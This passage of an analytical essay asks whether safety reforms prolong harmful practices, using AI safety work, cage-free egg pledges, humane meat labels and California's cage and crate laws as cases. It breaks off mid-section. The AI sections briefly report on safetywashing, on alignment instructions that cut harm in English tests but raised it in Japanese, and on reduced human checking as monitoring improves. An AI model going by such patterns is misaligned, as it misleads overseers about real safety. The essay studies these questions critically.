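# Does making a harmful practice safer help it survive? Evidence from farming, drugs, punishment and AI

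## The question and how to test it

AI safety work is research and engineering meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Much of it happens inside frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities, watch for misuse, and use alignment training to try to make models follow developers' intentions and refuse harmful requests. Some people who want these companies to stop building more powerful models, or to build them only under strict limits, think this work may do more harm than good. They argue that safer models are easier to sell and that people who see few accidents have little reason to demand a ban. Defenders of safety work answer that it prevents harm now and shows governments what they can require later.

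In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred describe two ways that safety work could help AI survive. First, techniques such as RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer, have arguably been crucial in making AI reliable enough to succeed commercially. Second, they take from the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne the argument that safety work may lower the chance that a complacent public ever backs a ban, by making accidents rarer and milder.

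In the autumn of 2026 the dispute reached the companies' employees, when Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, asked safety-minded staff to quit. The blogger Scott Alexander opposed such calls. According to Mowshowitz (2026), who disputes his position in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a worldwide pause would be best but probably will not happen. Without one, Alexander argues, a good outcome would depend largely on how seriously the companies take safety, and a campaign of resignations would make them take it less seriously.

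People have had much the same argument over hen cages, low-tar cigarettes, clean needles for drug users and court rules for executions. Those cases have long enough histories to check what happened.

### Two hypotheses

Legitimation happens when a reform makes a practice seem acceptable and so weakens pressure to end it. The testable form of this idea is that the practice grows larger or lasts longer than it would have without the reform. The hypothesis is false if places that made the practice safer then reduced it as fast as similar places that did not make it safer.

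A ratchet is a sequence in which each limit makes a stricter limit more likely and a return to the old rules harder. If reform works this way, strict laws should come sooner in places that already have mild ones, and repeals should be rare. Mild rules that stay unchanged for thirty years would be evidence against a ratchet, as would strict rules that arrive just as quickly in places that never had mild ones.

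Both hypotheses could be false, since a reform might reduce the harm without changing the practice's size or lifespan. Both could also be true, if customers relax while regulators grow bolder, and the outcome would then depend on which effect is larger. The Sentience Institute, a research group, compared several movements, including those against slavery, abortion and the death penalty. It found some weak evidence for one worry about complacency, which concerned court reforms to the death penalty. It also found evidence that modest reforms do not prevent more radical ones later, but this does not show that they help bring them about.

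### How safety could prolong a practice

The simplest way a safety improvement could help a harmful practice survive is by making the public less worried about it. Harm reduction is policy that lowers the damage done by a practice without requiring people to stop it. *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter in the US Institute of Medicine's tobacco report *Clearing the Smoke*, gives three ways a less harmful product can gain users: people who would have stayed away start, people who would have quit continue, and people who had quit return. They respond to perceived safety, meaning how safe they believe the practice is, which can differ from how safe it is. Voters may respond in a similar way. Project Phoenix, a British animal-advocacy newsletter, argues that an industry that appears to be solving its own problem rarely faces a demand to stop.

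Safety can also attract customers who were holding back. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation with customers and recruits, and the usefulness of the product, among the reasons for AI companies to do safety research. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify developers' safety claims. It lists more confident investment and deployment, "especially in high-stakes sectors of the economy", among the benefits. Someone who wants less AI in those sectors would see this as a drawback.

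People can promote a harmful practice as safer without making it safer. According to *Safetywashing* (2024), AI companies sometimes present gains in capability as gains in safety by reporting safety scores that rise with capability anyway. This is the worst combination for opponents of the practice, because the public worries less while the harm is no smaller.

If legislatures act in response to disasters, preventing small ones also removes the warnings that would prompt them to act. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne therefore consider accident leveraging, which means using accidents, when they occur, to win a ban or limit instead of putting effort into preventing them. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this would work, because firms can pass off a small accident as a fixable glitch, a very large one may come too late, and the most dangerous systems may give no warning.

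### Risk compensation, rebound and backfire

The remaining route is risk compensation, in which people take more risk because they feel better protected. It is one source of rebound, the added harm that offsets a safety gain because people do more of the practice, or do it faster or less carefully. If the rebound is larger than the gain, total harm rises, which is called a backfire.

Most of the evidence comes from roads. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman reported that drivers of safer cars had changed their behaviour by more than enough to offset the improvements. Later work did not support this. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in the time series, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. The research reviewed in *Principles of Harm Reduction* also found more speeding but fewer deaths. One study it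 cites estimated that air bags cut car fatalities by between 13.8 and 26.1 per cent. Deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and others outside the car went up, so some of the harm from riskier driving fell on people who had not bought the safer car.

Under a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, people act to keep the risk they perceive at a preferred level. If they judged risk accurately, their riskier behavior would eventually cancel every safety gain. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* distinguishes this theory from ordinary compensation and finds that people stood closer to a masked partner, but that the compensation was at best partial. The evidence on helmets is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which cyclists rode no faster with a helmet and another in which only men rode faster.

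Whether users can see a safety measure seems to affect how they respond to it. *Principles of Harm Reduction* quotes the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, who saw no measurable response to measures that users mostly cannot see, or to those that only soften a crash once it happens. The air-bag figures seem to conflict with his claim about measures that soften a crash.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the seat-belt argument to AI, where a company might compensate for better monitoring by giving its software longer tasks and checking it less. A gain can also be lost because an activity grows, even if nobody becomes more reckless. Self-driving electric cars should lower emissions per mile, yet *Position: AI Must Become Planet-Centered* (2026) cites an estimate that over their whole life cycle they may emit about 8 per cent more greenhouse gas than cars with drivers, partly because people would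 use them more.

### How safety could shorten a practice

Rules that require better buildings, tests and inspections raise the price of each unit, and a more expensive product usually sells less. A reader of Project Phoenix who organises for an animal charity said that companies may boast about their chicken-welfare pledges, but carrying on gets harder if new buildings reduce their profit margin. This effect is limited because high fixed costs can also drive out small producers and leave a few large ones with more political influence.

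Legal precedent works differently, because once a legislature has accepted that it may restrict a practice, opponents no longer have to win that point and can argue about how strict the limits should be. Enforcement then requires inspectors, whose records can expose problems the first law missed. *Frontier AI Auditing* predicts that audits will create a system for updating standards based on real outcomes, so the same institution could both attract investors and help prepare stricter rules.

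A campaign can also leave behind a stronger coalition. According to the Sentience Institute, British boycotts of slave-grown West Indian sugar, led by women who had little other political power, seem to have built momentum for the legislative campaign against slavery. Firms may also join such a coalition, because a company that has already paid for safer methods has a reason to want its competitors to pay for them too.

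### Counting the harm

Marlatt, in *Harm Reduction Come As You Are*, quotes a working group on drug policy that defined total harm as total use multiplied by the average harm per unit of use. *Principles of Harm Reduction* divides use further, into the number of users and how much each one uses. To compare a reform with an earlier end to the practice, the sum also needs a term for time:

total harm = amount per year × harm per unit × years

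If a reform cuts harm per unit by 30 per cent, total harm returns to its old level when amount × years grows by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. For a practice that was due to last 20 years, lasting 28.6 years at the same volume would cancel the whole gain. So would lasting 26 years at a volume 10 per cent higher, although neither change would do so alone. If amount × years grew by 20 per cent, total harm would fall by 16 per cent instead of 30, which is a rebound. Growth above about 43 per cent would increase total harm, which is a backfire.

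In general, a cut of a fraction *c* disappears when amount × years grows by *c*/(1 − *c*).

| Cut in harm per unit | Growth in amount × years that cancels it | Break-even length of a practice due to last 20 years, at constant volume |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22.2 years |
| 30% | 43% | 28.6 years |
| 50% | 100% | 40 years |
| 90% | 900% | 200 years |

Small improvements are therefore much easier to cancel than very large ones, so the legitimation argument is far more plausible against a cosmetic reform than against one that removes nearly all the danger. In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), the psychologist Robert MacCoun separates three aims of policy: fewer people doing something, less of it per person, and less damage each time. These aims are compatible, but progress on one can set back another. MacCoun attributes the complaint that harm reduction "sends the wrong message"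 partly to this trade-off and partly to more symbolic motives.

The calculation changes when the feared harm is a single catastrophe that can happen only once. With a constant yearly risk *p*, the chance of disaster within *T* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*. A yearly risk of 2 per cent gives an 18.3 per cent chance of disaster over 10 years, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent gives an 18.2 per cent chance over 20 years. Halving the yearly risk therefore gains almost nothing if it doubles the period of exposure. But on the safer path the accumulated risk after ten years is only 9.6 per cent, and a ban at that point would keep it there. The yearly risk may not stay constant, however. If each generation of a technology is more dangerous than the last, the added years carry the most risk.

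### Why the comparison is hard

Records can show a practice's volume and the injuries it caused, but nobody can observe how long it would have lasted without a reform, and that can determine whether the reform did more good than harm. If reformers make a practice 30 per cent less harmful in year 5 and a legislature bans it in year 25, those twenty years do as much damage as fourteen years of the old practice. The historical record is the same whether the practice would otherwise have ended in year 15 or year 40. In the first case, the old practice would have done only ten more years of damage, so the reform made things worse. In the second, it would have done 35 more years of damage, so the reform and the ban together prevented more than half the harm.

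The fact that reform came before abolition is only weak evidence that it caused abolition. Mild limits nearly always come before strict ones because they are easier to pass, and growing public disgust could produce both without one causing the other. Reform also tends to start where a practice is already weak. The Sentience Institute notes that campaigners against slavery and the death penalty won their first legislative victories in places that did not regularly use either, and such places might well have abolished them early anyway. Similarly, an industry's growth after a reform is weak evidence that the reform helped it, because the industry may already have been growing.

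Better evidence comes from comparing similar places with and without the reform, and from traces of the mechanism, such as an advertisement that uses the new rule as a selling point or a later statute that borrows its wording. The Sentience Institute advises against relying heavily on any single case and gives more weight to patterns that recur across movements. Its own correlations are suggestive at most, because they rest on a few movements that its researcher scored by judgement.

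### Gorz's distinction

Socialists faced the problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Sterri and Skjelbred ask whether socialists should oppose social-democratic reforms that improve workers' lives, for fear that these will pacify the working class. The French writer André Gorz, in *Strategy for Labor* (1964), declined to choose between reform and revolution and classified reforms by how they affect power. A "reformist reform" is limited to what the existing system can accommodate, and tends to stabilise it. A "non-reformist reform" is based on what people need and shifts power towards them, which leaves the system weaker against their next demand. Gorz had in mind reforms such as giving workers control over how a factory runs.

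Prison abolitionists use the same test. Project Phoenix, citing the American group Critical Resistance, contrasts a moratorium on prison building with electronic monitoring. The moratorium shrinks the system, while monitoring is presented as a gentler alternative to prison but can bring more people under surveillance.

The distinction between reformist and non-reformist reforms is useful, but it is easy to apply in hindsight, by calling a reform non-reformist if abolition followed and reformist if it didn't. The distinction can serve as a test only if researchers decide in advance which features of a reform matter.

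### Six questions for each case

1. Is the safety real or only perceived? A measure can succeed exactly where people check it and fail elsewhere. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated groups of ten AI agents and raised the share that had instructions to behave ethically. An index of harmful group behaviour fell sharply in English and rose in Japanese, though the reversal depended on the model. A developer who tested only in English would have seen a clear success.

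2. Is it compulsory? The forum post *Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* ("p doom" is slang for the probability of catastrophe) argues that optional safeguards slow the cautious companies and let reckless ones take the lead, whereas enforced ones slow everybody. It matters too whom the rule binds. In the mathematical model of *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), weak rules that bind only the firms adapting an AI system to particular uses can backfire, while adequate rules on both those firms and the original developer improve safety and performance together.

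3. Who pays? A cost that producers bear can shrink the practice. If taxpayers cover it, or if customers gladly pay a premium, the safer version may become a profitable new line.

4. Did the amount change, and did it change more than in places without the reform?

5. What did the industry do? Producers may fight a rule, evade it, advertise it or lobby to extend it to their rivals. Fierce resistance is some evidence against legitimation, since a firm that expected to gain respectability would hardly spend money to avoid it, though firms can misjudge their own interests.

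6. What law followed? The relevant facts are how soon it came, whether it built on the first law or replaced it, and whether anyone managed to repeal either. A first law can also forbid lower levels of government to go further, and then the mild limit is itself the obstacle to a strict one.

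## Cage-free pledges and humane labels on meat and eggs

Battery cages are small wire cages, set in long rows, that give each laying hen less room than a sheet of paper. Around 2015, animal charities began persuading many American food companies to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. More than 100 companies, including Unilever, Nestlé and Aldi, have pledged to buy only cage-free eggs, often by 2025.

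The pledges intensified an old dispute in the animal movement. Abolitionists, who campaign only for an end to animal use, fear that such reforms make eating eggs socially acceptable again. Welfarists, who also campaign for better treatment, think the reforms help hens now and make the next demand easier to win.

### What the pledges promise, and who kept them

Cage-free hens usually live indoors. According to the trade paper Poultry Times, they must be able to roam the building and must have litter, nests, perches and areas for scratching. To certify eggs as cage-free, United Egg Producers, an industry cooperative, requires 1 square foot of floor per hen if the birds can also use raised levels, and 1.5 square feet if they can't. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA), which wants people to stop eating eggs, notes in *The Failure of Cage-Free Housing Systems to Reduce Overall Hen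 Suffering* (2026) that hatcheries can still trim the chicks' beaks and kill the males. PETA argues that cage-free sheds improve some parts of a hen's life, but that the birds breathe more dust and ammonia, peck each other more and break more bones. It calls the overall gain minimal.

If PETA is right about that, even a weak legitimation effect could cancel the gain, because a small increase in egg farming is enough to outweigh a small reduction in each hen's suffering. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much cage-free housing helps hens, which is a separate question from how the public reacts.

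The share of American laying hens outside cages was about 7 per cent in 2015 and has risen quickly since. The Humane League's *The Tipping Point* (2025) puts it at 38.5 per cent in mid-2024 and 45.7 per cent in June 2025, and the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics* puts it at about 48 per cent in May 2026. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026) estimated the cage-free flock at 148.8 million hens at the start of July. The share is still well below the 76 per cent that, according to an earlier department estimate cited by PETA, would be needed by 2026 to meet projected demand.

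The number of caged hens can also rise while the cage-free share is rising. The Humane League counted 154.9 million hens in cages in June 2025, the lowest number on record. Producers then rebuilt their flocks after that year's losses. *Egg production showing increases for first half of 2026* (Strickland, 2026) gives a total of 312.9 million table-egg hens for February. If the total was about the same in July, more than 160 million of them were in cages.

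Companies vary widely in how well they keep their cage-free pledges. The Humane League, which campaigns for the pledges, graded food manufacturers in a report covered by *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026). Danone, Hershey and Campbell's had reached 100 per cent cage-free eggs, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed their 2025 deadlines and removed their policies. *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*, from Humane World for Animals, reports that the supermarket chain also missed its 2025 target. The only penalty for breaking a pledge is bad publicity, though ten states now have cage-free laws as well.

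The pledges seem to have cost the industry something. The Humane League (2026) reports that egg producers stopped announcing new or larger caged farms in 2021, and a company that has paid for cage-free buildings has little reason to return to cages. Ohlemeier mentions that some manufacturers, such as Conagra and PepsiCo, made progress partly by changing recipes to use fewer eggs. In those products, the reform reduced the number of eggs used as well as the harm per egg.

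### Francione's objection and the welfarist reply

The best-known critic of such campaigns is the American legal scholar Gary Francione, who set out his case in a 2010 debate with the political theorist Robert Garner. Francione wants people to stop treating any animals, including pets, as property. He argues that welfare reform leads the public to believe that farmed animals live better than they had thought, and so to object less to farming. He also argues that it reinforces what he calls "the property paradigm", in which an animal's economic value comes before its interests. In his view, campaigning for better sheds implies that using hens is acceptable if farmers treat them well enough, whatever the campaigners privately believe.

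PETA now makes the charge in more commercial terms, arguing that cage-free labels let producers charge a premium and make kind people feel they can buy eggs with a clear conscience. Its best evidence is a report on the cage-free transition, funded partly by United Egg Producers, which described cage-free marketing as a chance for a "reset" in how consumers and activists see the industry. Campaigners sometimes promote the commercial benefits too. The Humane League's report on manufacturers cites a finding that sales of products with environmental or social claims grew by 28 per cent over five years, against 20 per cent for products without them. That may persuade a food company to keep its promise, but abolitionists would expect campaigners to end up making this kind of argument.

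Welfarists reply that reform builds momentum. When a big company gives up cages, people learn that others care about hens, and they may then feel more outrage at what remains. Campaigners gain contacts and experience for the next demand, and higher costs weaken the industry. The Sentience Institute adds that a reform that raised profits would probably not have needed a campaign. It also notes that concessions came quickly in 2015 and 2016, when cage-free pledges led to company policies on chickens raised for meat and a promise from United Egg Producers to end the killing of male chicks.

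Evidence can settle only part of this dispute. Someone who believes that animals have a right not to be property may refuse to negotiate over shed sizes even if doing so would bring abolition sooner, while someone who cares only about suffering should drop reforms if they prolong farming enough to increase total suffering. The factual question is whether reforms make people more or less willing to go further. This question has practical consequences. In February 2026, while a federal court was considering the Trump administration's suit against California's cage-free egg laws, PETA (2026) sent the judge its white paper on the failings of cage-free farms.

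### An experiment with 1,520 Americans

*The Effects of Exposure to Information About Animal Welfare Reforms* (2022) tested the factual question directly. The researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and recruited US adults through Prolific, an online survey service. They kept the 1,520 people who finished and passed an attention check. Each participant read one of three short articles, assigned at random, about companies' pledges to buy only cage-free eggs, the use of battery cages, or traffic jams.

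Five questions on a seven-point scale then measured participants' opposition to animal farming. Participants rated their support for bans on factory farming, slaughterhouses and all animal farming, their willingness to join a demonstration, and their discomfort with how the food industry uses animals. Separate questions measured their support for further welfare reforms, such as better conditions for pigs.

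| Comparison | Opposition to animal farming: difference in points (95% interval) | *d* | Support for further reforms: difference in points (95% interval) | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery-cage article vs traffic | +0.23 (0.03 to 0.44) | 0.17 | +0.25 (0.06 to 0.44) | 0.19 |
| Reform article vs traffic | +0.14 (−0.07 to 0.35) | 0.10 | +0.19 (0.004 to 0.38) | 0.15 |
| Reform article vs battery-cage article | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.11) | −0.07 | −0.05 (−0.24 to 0.13) | −0.04 |

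The *d* column gives the difference in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 counts as small. Only the battery-cage article raised opposition by a statistically significant amount, although the researchers had predicted that the reform article would raise it most. But the difference between the two articles' effects could easily be due to chance, and when the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the reform article's effect grew to 0.15, nearly as large as the battery-cage article's.

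The interval is stronger evidence against Francione's argument than the missing effect alone. Its lower end is a fall of 0.07 points on a seven-point scale, so reform news is unlikely to have reduced opposition by much. The results also count against his first mechanism. People who had read about the pledges were less likely than the traffic group to believe that farmed animals are treated well, perhaps because an article about getting rid of cages has to mention them. That belief did not explain any of the differences in opposition.

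His second mechanism is harder to dismiss. As a stand-in for the property paradigm, the researchers measured agreement with statements such as that animals are ultimately here to serve human needs. The reform article may have slightly lowered opposition through its effect on these beliefs, compared with the battery-cage article. This effect was tiny (*d* = −0.04) and narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.076), but it was larger than some of the significant effects. However, reading about reforms also made people more optimistic that factory farming would end, and more optimistic people tended to show higher opposition.

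Reading about one reform made people slightly more supportive of further reforms, but no more willing to change what they ate or to take part in activism against cages. The increased support is some evidence of a ratchet, although it comes from an exploratory analysis and only just reached significance (*p* = 0.044).

The experiment measured how a neutral news story affected readers' opinions within minutes. Shoppers, by contrast, see "cage-free" on cartons for years, beside a picture of a happy hen and usually with no description of a cage. All three groups also lived in a country where cage-free eggs were already on sale, so comparing them could not reveal any reassurance those eggs had already given. If reform has its effect by leaving campaigners less cruelty to expose, an experiment on individual readers would not detect that either.

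### What people bought

*The Effect of Proposition 2 on the Demand for Eggs in California* (Lusk, 2011) tracked egg sales at shop checkouts around San Francisco and Oakland from January 2007 to January 2009. Californians voted in 2008 on Proposition 2, a measure to ban battery cages. The paper used Dallas, where the main newspaper did not cover the measure, as a comparison. In the Bay Area, demand for cage-free eggs rose by 180 per cent and for organic eggs by 20 per cent, while demand for other eggs fell. In Dallas, demand for cage-free and organic eggs hardly changed.

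The 180 per cent figure is so high because few people had been buying cage-free eggs. Animal Charity Evaluators found that cage-free and organic eggs each increased their share of total egg spending by only about one percentage point. Weekly spending on all eggs rose from $1.286 million to $1.335 million, which could easily be due to chance. The group concluded that the publicity moved some shoppers to more expensive eggs but did not reduce overall demand for eggs.

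This gives little support to either side. Months of argument about cages did not produce the drop in egg-eating that the momentum theory might predict, and there is no clear sign that Californians ate more eggs because they felt better about them. Lusk's data also cover a campaign for a reform, when voters were hearing how bad cages were. Reassurance would be more likely after the cages were gone.

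In *Impacts of animal well-being and welfare media on meat demand*, Tonsor and Olynk (2011) compared the number of American news articles on animal welfare with demand for meat in each quarter from 1982 to 2008. More coverage was associated with slightly lower demand for pork and poultry, but not for beef, and the lost sales did not shift to other meats. They estimated that if coverage had not increased, demand for poultry between 1999 and 2008 would have grown by about 5 per cent more, and demand for pork by about 2.7 per cent more.

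Tonsor and Olynk had no comparison city like Dallas. Animal Charity Evaluators notes that growing public concern could have produced both the articles and the lower demand, which would make the estimates too high. *Media Coverage of Animal Handling and Welfare*, an earlier paper by Tonsor, Olynk and Wolf (2009), found that the conclusions about total meat demand and about how long the effect lasted depended on how articles were counted. The coverage also included undercover investigations, so much of it was probably more like the experiment's battery-cage article than its reform article.

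Mercy For Animals' *Welfare Reforms and Meat Consumption*, a 2016 experiment by Caldwell, found the most favourable result for welfarists. It recruited 1,600 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. People who read about welfare policies for hens and pigs were more likely than people who read about unrelated policies to say they would eat fewer animal products. Mercy For Animals campaigns for such policies, and the articles in its experiment used more persuasive language than those in the 2022 experiment, which found no change in what people planned to eat.

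People's plans to eat less meat are weak evidence that they will do so. Rethink Priorities' *Effectiveness of a theory informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat* describes two studies of the same film. In one, viewers questioned straight after the film were far more likely than a control group to say they would cut down on meat. In the more rigorous study, researchers asked what people had actually eaten, and the answers suggested that such intentions did not lead people to eat less meat.

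### Do labels ease the conscience?

Unlike a ban, a welfare label gives shoppers a new option without removing the old one. Suppose caged eggs cost $2.00 a dozen, cage-free eggs $2.60 and a plant-based substitute $3.50. A ban on cages raises the lowest egg price to $2.60, which cuts the extra cost of the substitute from $1.50 to $0.90, while a label leaves both unchanged. Labels therefore work almost entirely through their effect on buyers' attitudes.

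Humane labels could lead to moral licensing, in which a person who has done something good feels freer to do something less good afterwards. A shopper who buys certified chicken might then feel entitled to buy ordinary bacon, or might drop a plan to give up meat. If this effect were strong enough, a label could increase the number of animals on farms while improving the lives of some of them.

Many buyers think farm animals are treated better than they are. In a 2017 poll, 75 per cent of US adults said that the animal products they bought usually came from humanely treated animals, although the Sentience Institute estimates that less than 1 per cent of farmed animals live outside factory farms. PETA's *Most Americans Don't Know What 'Cage-Free' Really Means* reports that in a June 2026 Harris Poll of 2,007 adults, 49 per cent wrongly thought that cage-free hens could go outdoors, and only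 28 per cent picked the correct description. Neither poll measured beliefs from before "cage-free" labels appeared, so people may already have thought that hens were well treated. The polls also don't show that anyone ate more eggs because of a mistaken belief.

The most direct evidence against labels comes from an online survey in Flanders, Belgium, in January 2023. It used a model of harmful customs that Gulesci and colleagues published in 2021. In this model, a milder custom is a stepping stone if people will move to it from the old one and then on to something better, and a trap if they will move to it and stay. The outcome depends on whether people would leave the majority before others do, so the survey asked respondents to rate, from 0 to 100, how much they would like eating one food while almost everyone else ate the same food or a different one.

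The survey described an imaginary label for meat that cost 50 per cent more and involved half the suffering. Among 117 people who had eaten meat in the past week, eating certified meat when everyone else did scored 67, while being vegetarian in that situation scored about 52. When everyone else ate ordinary meat, joining them scored 57 and being vegetarian scored about 48. Certified meat therefore widened the gap from roughly 10 points to 15. The gap widened more among 124 frequent meat eaters, for whom the alternative was eating mostly meat substitutes. They were almost indifferent between the two options when ordinary meat was the norm (a gap of about 1 point), but preferred the majority's food by about 14 points when certified meat was the norm.

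As abolitionists predict, people liked meat more when it involved less suffering, and they became less willing to give it up. But respondents were rating hypothetical scenarios, as no such label was on sale in Belgium at the time, and their answers deserve the same suspicion as the good intentions in Caldwell's experiment. The averages also hide any minority who would switch, and these people matter most to changing a custom because they could make it easier for others to follow. The first group was also unwilling to go vegetarian when the alternative was ordinary meat, so the label may not have prevented a change they would otherwise have made.

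A good test would follow the same households for several years and compare how much meat they bought before and after a certified product reached their local shop. Similar towns where the product arrived later would serve as a control. Lusk's data come closest, but they record sales by area, not by household, so they can't show whether people who switched to cage-free eggs went on to buy more or fewer eggs.

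### Why the Sentience Institute leans towards momentum

The Sentience Institute reviewed the arguments on both sides and judges that momentum from welfare reforms probably outweighs complacency. Some of its evidence is thin. It notes that European countries with stronger animal protection tend to have more vegetarians, but acknowledges that general concern for animals could explain both. It also cites a study of 1,617 social media comments on companies' welfare announcements, of which only 3 said outright that the reform was enough. The same study found 127 comments that welcomed the move to cage-free eggs as good for hens, and only 15 of those asked for anything more. The other commenters may have been satisfied, or they may not have thought about what should come next.

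The institute reports "significant majority agreement" among researchers in the field, which it defines as roughly 80 per cent agreement among the about 20 people who had thought hardest about the questions. Fifteen of them answered its survey in June 2017. The field is small, and many people in it have worked on welfare campaigns or know someone who has. The institute warns that this may bias them towards momentum. It suspects that frustration with slow progress biases others the opposite way. The agreement also predates the 2022 experiment and the Flemish survey.

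Its most useful observation is that the arguments for momentum apply more strongly to further welfare reforms than to a fall in the number of animals. The experiment found the same split. Support for the next reform was slightly higher, but opposition to farming itself did not clearly change. American egg consumption also fits this pattern. According to PETA, it rose from 255 eggs per person in 2004 to 273 in 2024, which PETA calls a 15 per cent increase but is actually 7 per cent. Without a comparison country, we can't tell whether cage-free eggs caused the rise, but the reforms plainly did not bring consumption down.

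Even the next welfare reform can take a long time. The European Union finished phasing out battery cages in 2012, and in 2021 the European Commission promised to phase out cages. Campaigners were still waiting for the legislation in November 2026, according to Humane World for Animals' *EU delays on cage rules prolong hens’ suffering*.

The institute also cites the British campaign against slavery, where small reforms, such as an 11-hour limit on the slaves' working day, seem to have created more momentum than complacency. It suggests three reasons: campaigners presented the limits as steps towards ending slavery, they did not exaggerate the benefits, and slaveholders largely failed to carry out the limits. By 1830 officials had concluded that the milder approach had failed, and Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833. If the same pattern holds for eggs, broken cage-free pledges may help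 the abolitionist cause more than kept ones, provided that campaigners have not already told the public that cage-free eggs are the solution.

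## California's laws on cages for hens and crates for pigs

Anyone who breaks California's rules on cages and crates risks a fine or even jail, while a food company that breaks a cage-free pledge risks some bad publicity. The rules cover what shops sell as well as what farmers do, so a producer who moves to Iowa must still follow them to sell in California. The first of these rules took effect in 2015, and economists have since measured what happened to hens, pork and prices.

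### From Proposition 2 to full enforcement

In 2008, 63 per cent of California's voters approved Proposition 2. It gave farmers until January 2015 to house laying hens, breeding sows and veal calves so that the animals could stand up, lie down, turn around and fully extend their limbs. Its main targets were the battery cage and the gestation crate, a stall about 2 feet by 7 that is too small for a pregnant sow to turn around in. The measure did not specify dimensions, and it applied only to farms in California.

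The state's producers complained that they would have to pay for new housing while competitors elsewhere would not. According to Beef Magazine, this led the legislature in 2010 to extend the rule to all eggs sold in California, wherever the hens lived. The new law, AB 1437, also took effect in 2015. Missouri, Nebraska, Oklahoma, Alabama and Iowa sued to block it, as Legal Planet's *Closely Confined Chickens, Interstate Conflict & the Dormant Commerce Clause* (2014) describes. Lusk explains in *California Animal Welfare Laws Impacts Egg Prices Nationwide* that such suits failed because courts held that state attorneys general, who do not produce eggs, had no legal right (standing) to sue.

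In 2018 Californians approved Proposition 12, again with 63 per cent of the vote. It required cage-free housing for hens by 2022 and at least 24 square feet of floor for each breeding pig. It also banned the sale of eggs, pork and veal from farms that did not meet its standards. California raises very few pigs, so the law affected pork almost entirely through the sales ban.

The National Pork Producers Council, the industry's main lobby group, challenged Proposition 12 under the "dormant commerce clause", the doctrine that a state may not unduly burden trade between states, even where Congress has passed no law. The Supreme Court upheld the measure in May 2023. California began to enforce the pork rules in July 2023, with a transition period for meat already in the supply chain, and enforced them fully from January 2024.

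### Fewer hens in California

*The Impact of Farm Animal Housing Restrictions on Egg Prices* (Mullally and Lusk, 2017) estimates how many hens California would have had without the rules. It uses 16 years of monthly data on egg production and farmers' input prices to forecast what production would have been, then tests for when actual production diverged from the forecast. By July 2016, the number of hens and the number of eggs were both about 35 per cent below the level expected without the law.

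To estimate the effect on prices, they compared five years of supermarket scanner data from three markets in California and three control markets. Subtracting the change in the control markets from the change in California removes the effect of shocks that hit both, such as the 2015 bird flu outbreak. Between December 2014 and September 2016, a dozen eggs cost about 22 per cent more than they would have without the rules. The increase fell from about 33 per cent at the start to about 9 per cent in the last six months.

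That improvement may not be due to farmers. In Purdue University's *California animal welfare laws led to higher egg prices, lower production*, Mullally points out that the industry's recovery from bird flu left a glut of eggs, which made it easy to send more to California. Malone and Lusk (2016), in *Putting the Chicken Before the Egg Price*, had earlier used daily prices to estimate a price increase of $0.48 to $1.08 a dozen, depending on the method.

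The 35 per cent figure covers only hens in California. Farmers there began keeping fewer hens in each cage years before the deadline, to give each bird more room. Shops replaced the lost eggs with eggs from other states, so at that stage the law mostly shifted egg production out of California.

Hens in California laid more than 5 billion eggs a year up to 2013. Cutting 5 billion by 35 per cent removes 1.75 billion eggs. If other states had sent California 1.75 billion more eggs a year, the country would have had as many hens as before. If they had sent only 750 million more, Californians would have bought a billion fewer eggs, about what 3.5 million hens lay in a year.

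Mullally and Lusk found that imports made up the difference until around January 2015. Imports then fell because many producers in other states did not meet the rules that now applied to them, so Californians ended up with fewer eggs. Those producers could still sell their eggs elsewhere, but Mullally and Lusk did not track those eggs.

In *Animal Welfare Reforms Are Looking Significantly Better for Animals*, Freitas-Groff took the results as evidence against Francione's view that reform helps the industry. He reported that California had about 10 million fewer hens because of the law, but warned that the true reduction must be smaller once imports are counted. Even the 10 million looks high, because the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, puts the state's flock at about 19 million in 2014, and 35 per cent of that is less than 7 million. The institution gives a more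 recent figure of 14.5 million hens, and says that nearly two-thirds of California's eggs now come from other states.

Carter, Schaefer and Scheitrum (2021), in *Piecemeal Farm Regulation and the U.S. Commerce Clause*, found that the California law raised egg prices across the country. After an initial jump, wholesale prices in other regions stayed 7 to 10 cents above their old long-term level. This lasting rise suggests that eggs became scarcer everywhere, so the law probably reduced the national flock. The reduction was probably small, though, because people buy nearly as many eggs when the price goes up.

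The same paper found that more hens outside California moved into housing that met the state's standard, and that the rule shut many small producers out of the Californian market, leaving fewer, larger ones to supply it. Between 2015 and 2017, American consumers paid almost $2.7 billion extra, of which $1.98 billion came from people outside California, who had no vote on the rule.

### Dearer pork, and less of it

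Economists at North Dakota State University and the US Department of Agriculture used weekly supermarket scanner data up to June 2025 to compare changes in pork prices and purchases in California with those in the rest of the country (Lwin, Cooper and colleagues, 2025, *California Retail Pork Prices and Consumption*). They concluded that the law had raised the price of regulated pork by about 20 per cent and cut the amount of pork people bought by about 15 per cent. Loins changed most, with prices up 32 per cent and sales down 31 per cent. Neither effect had faded after two years.

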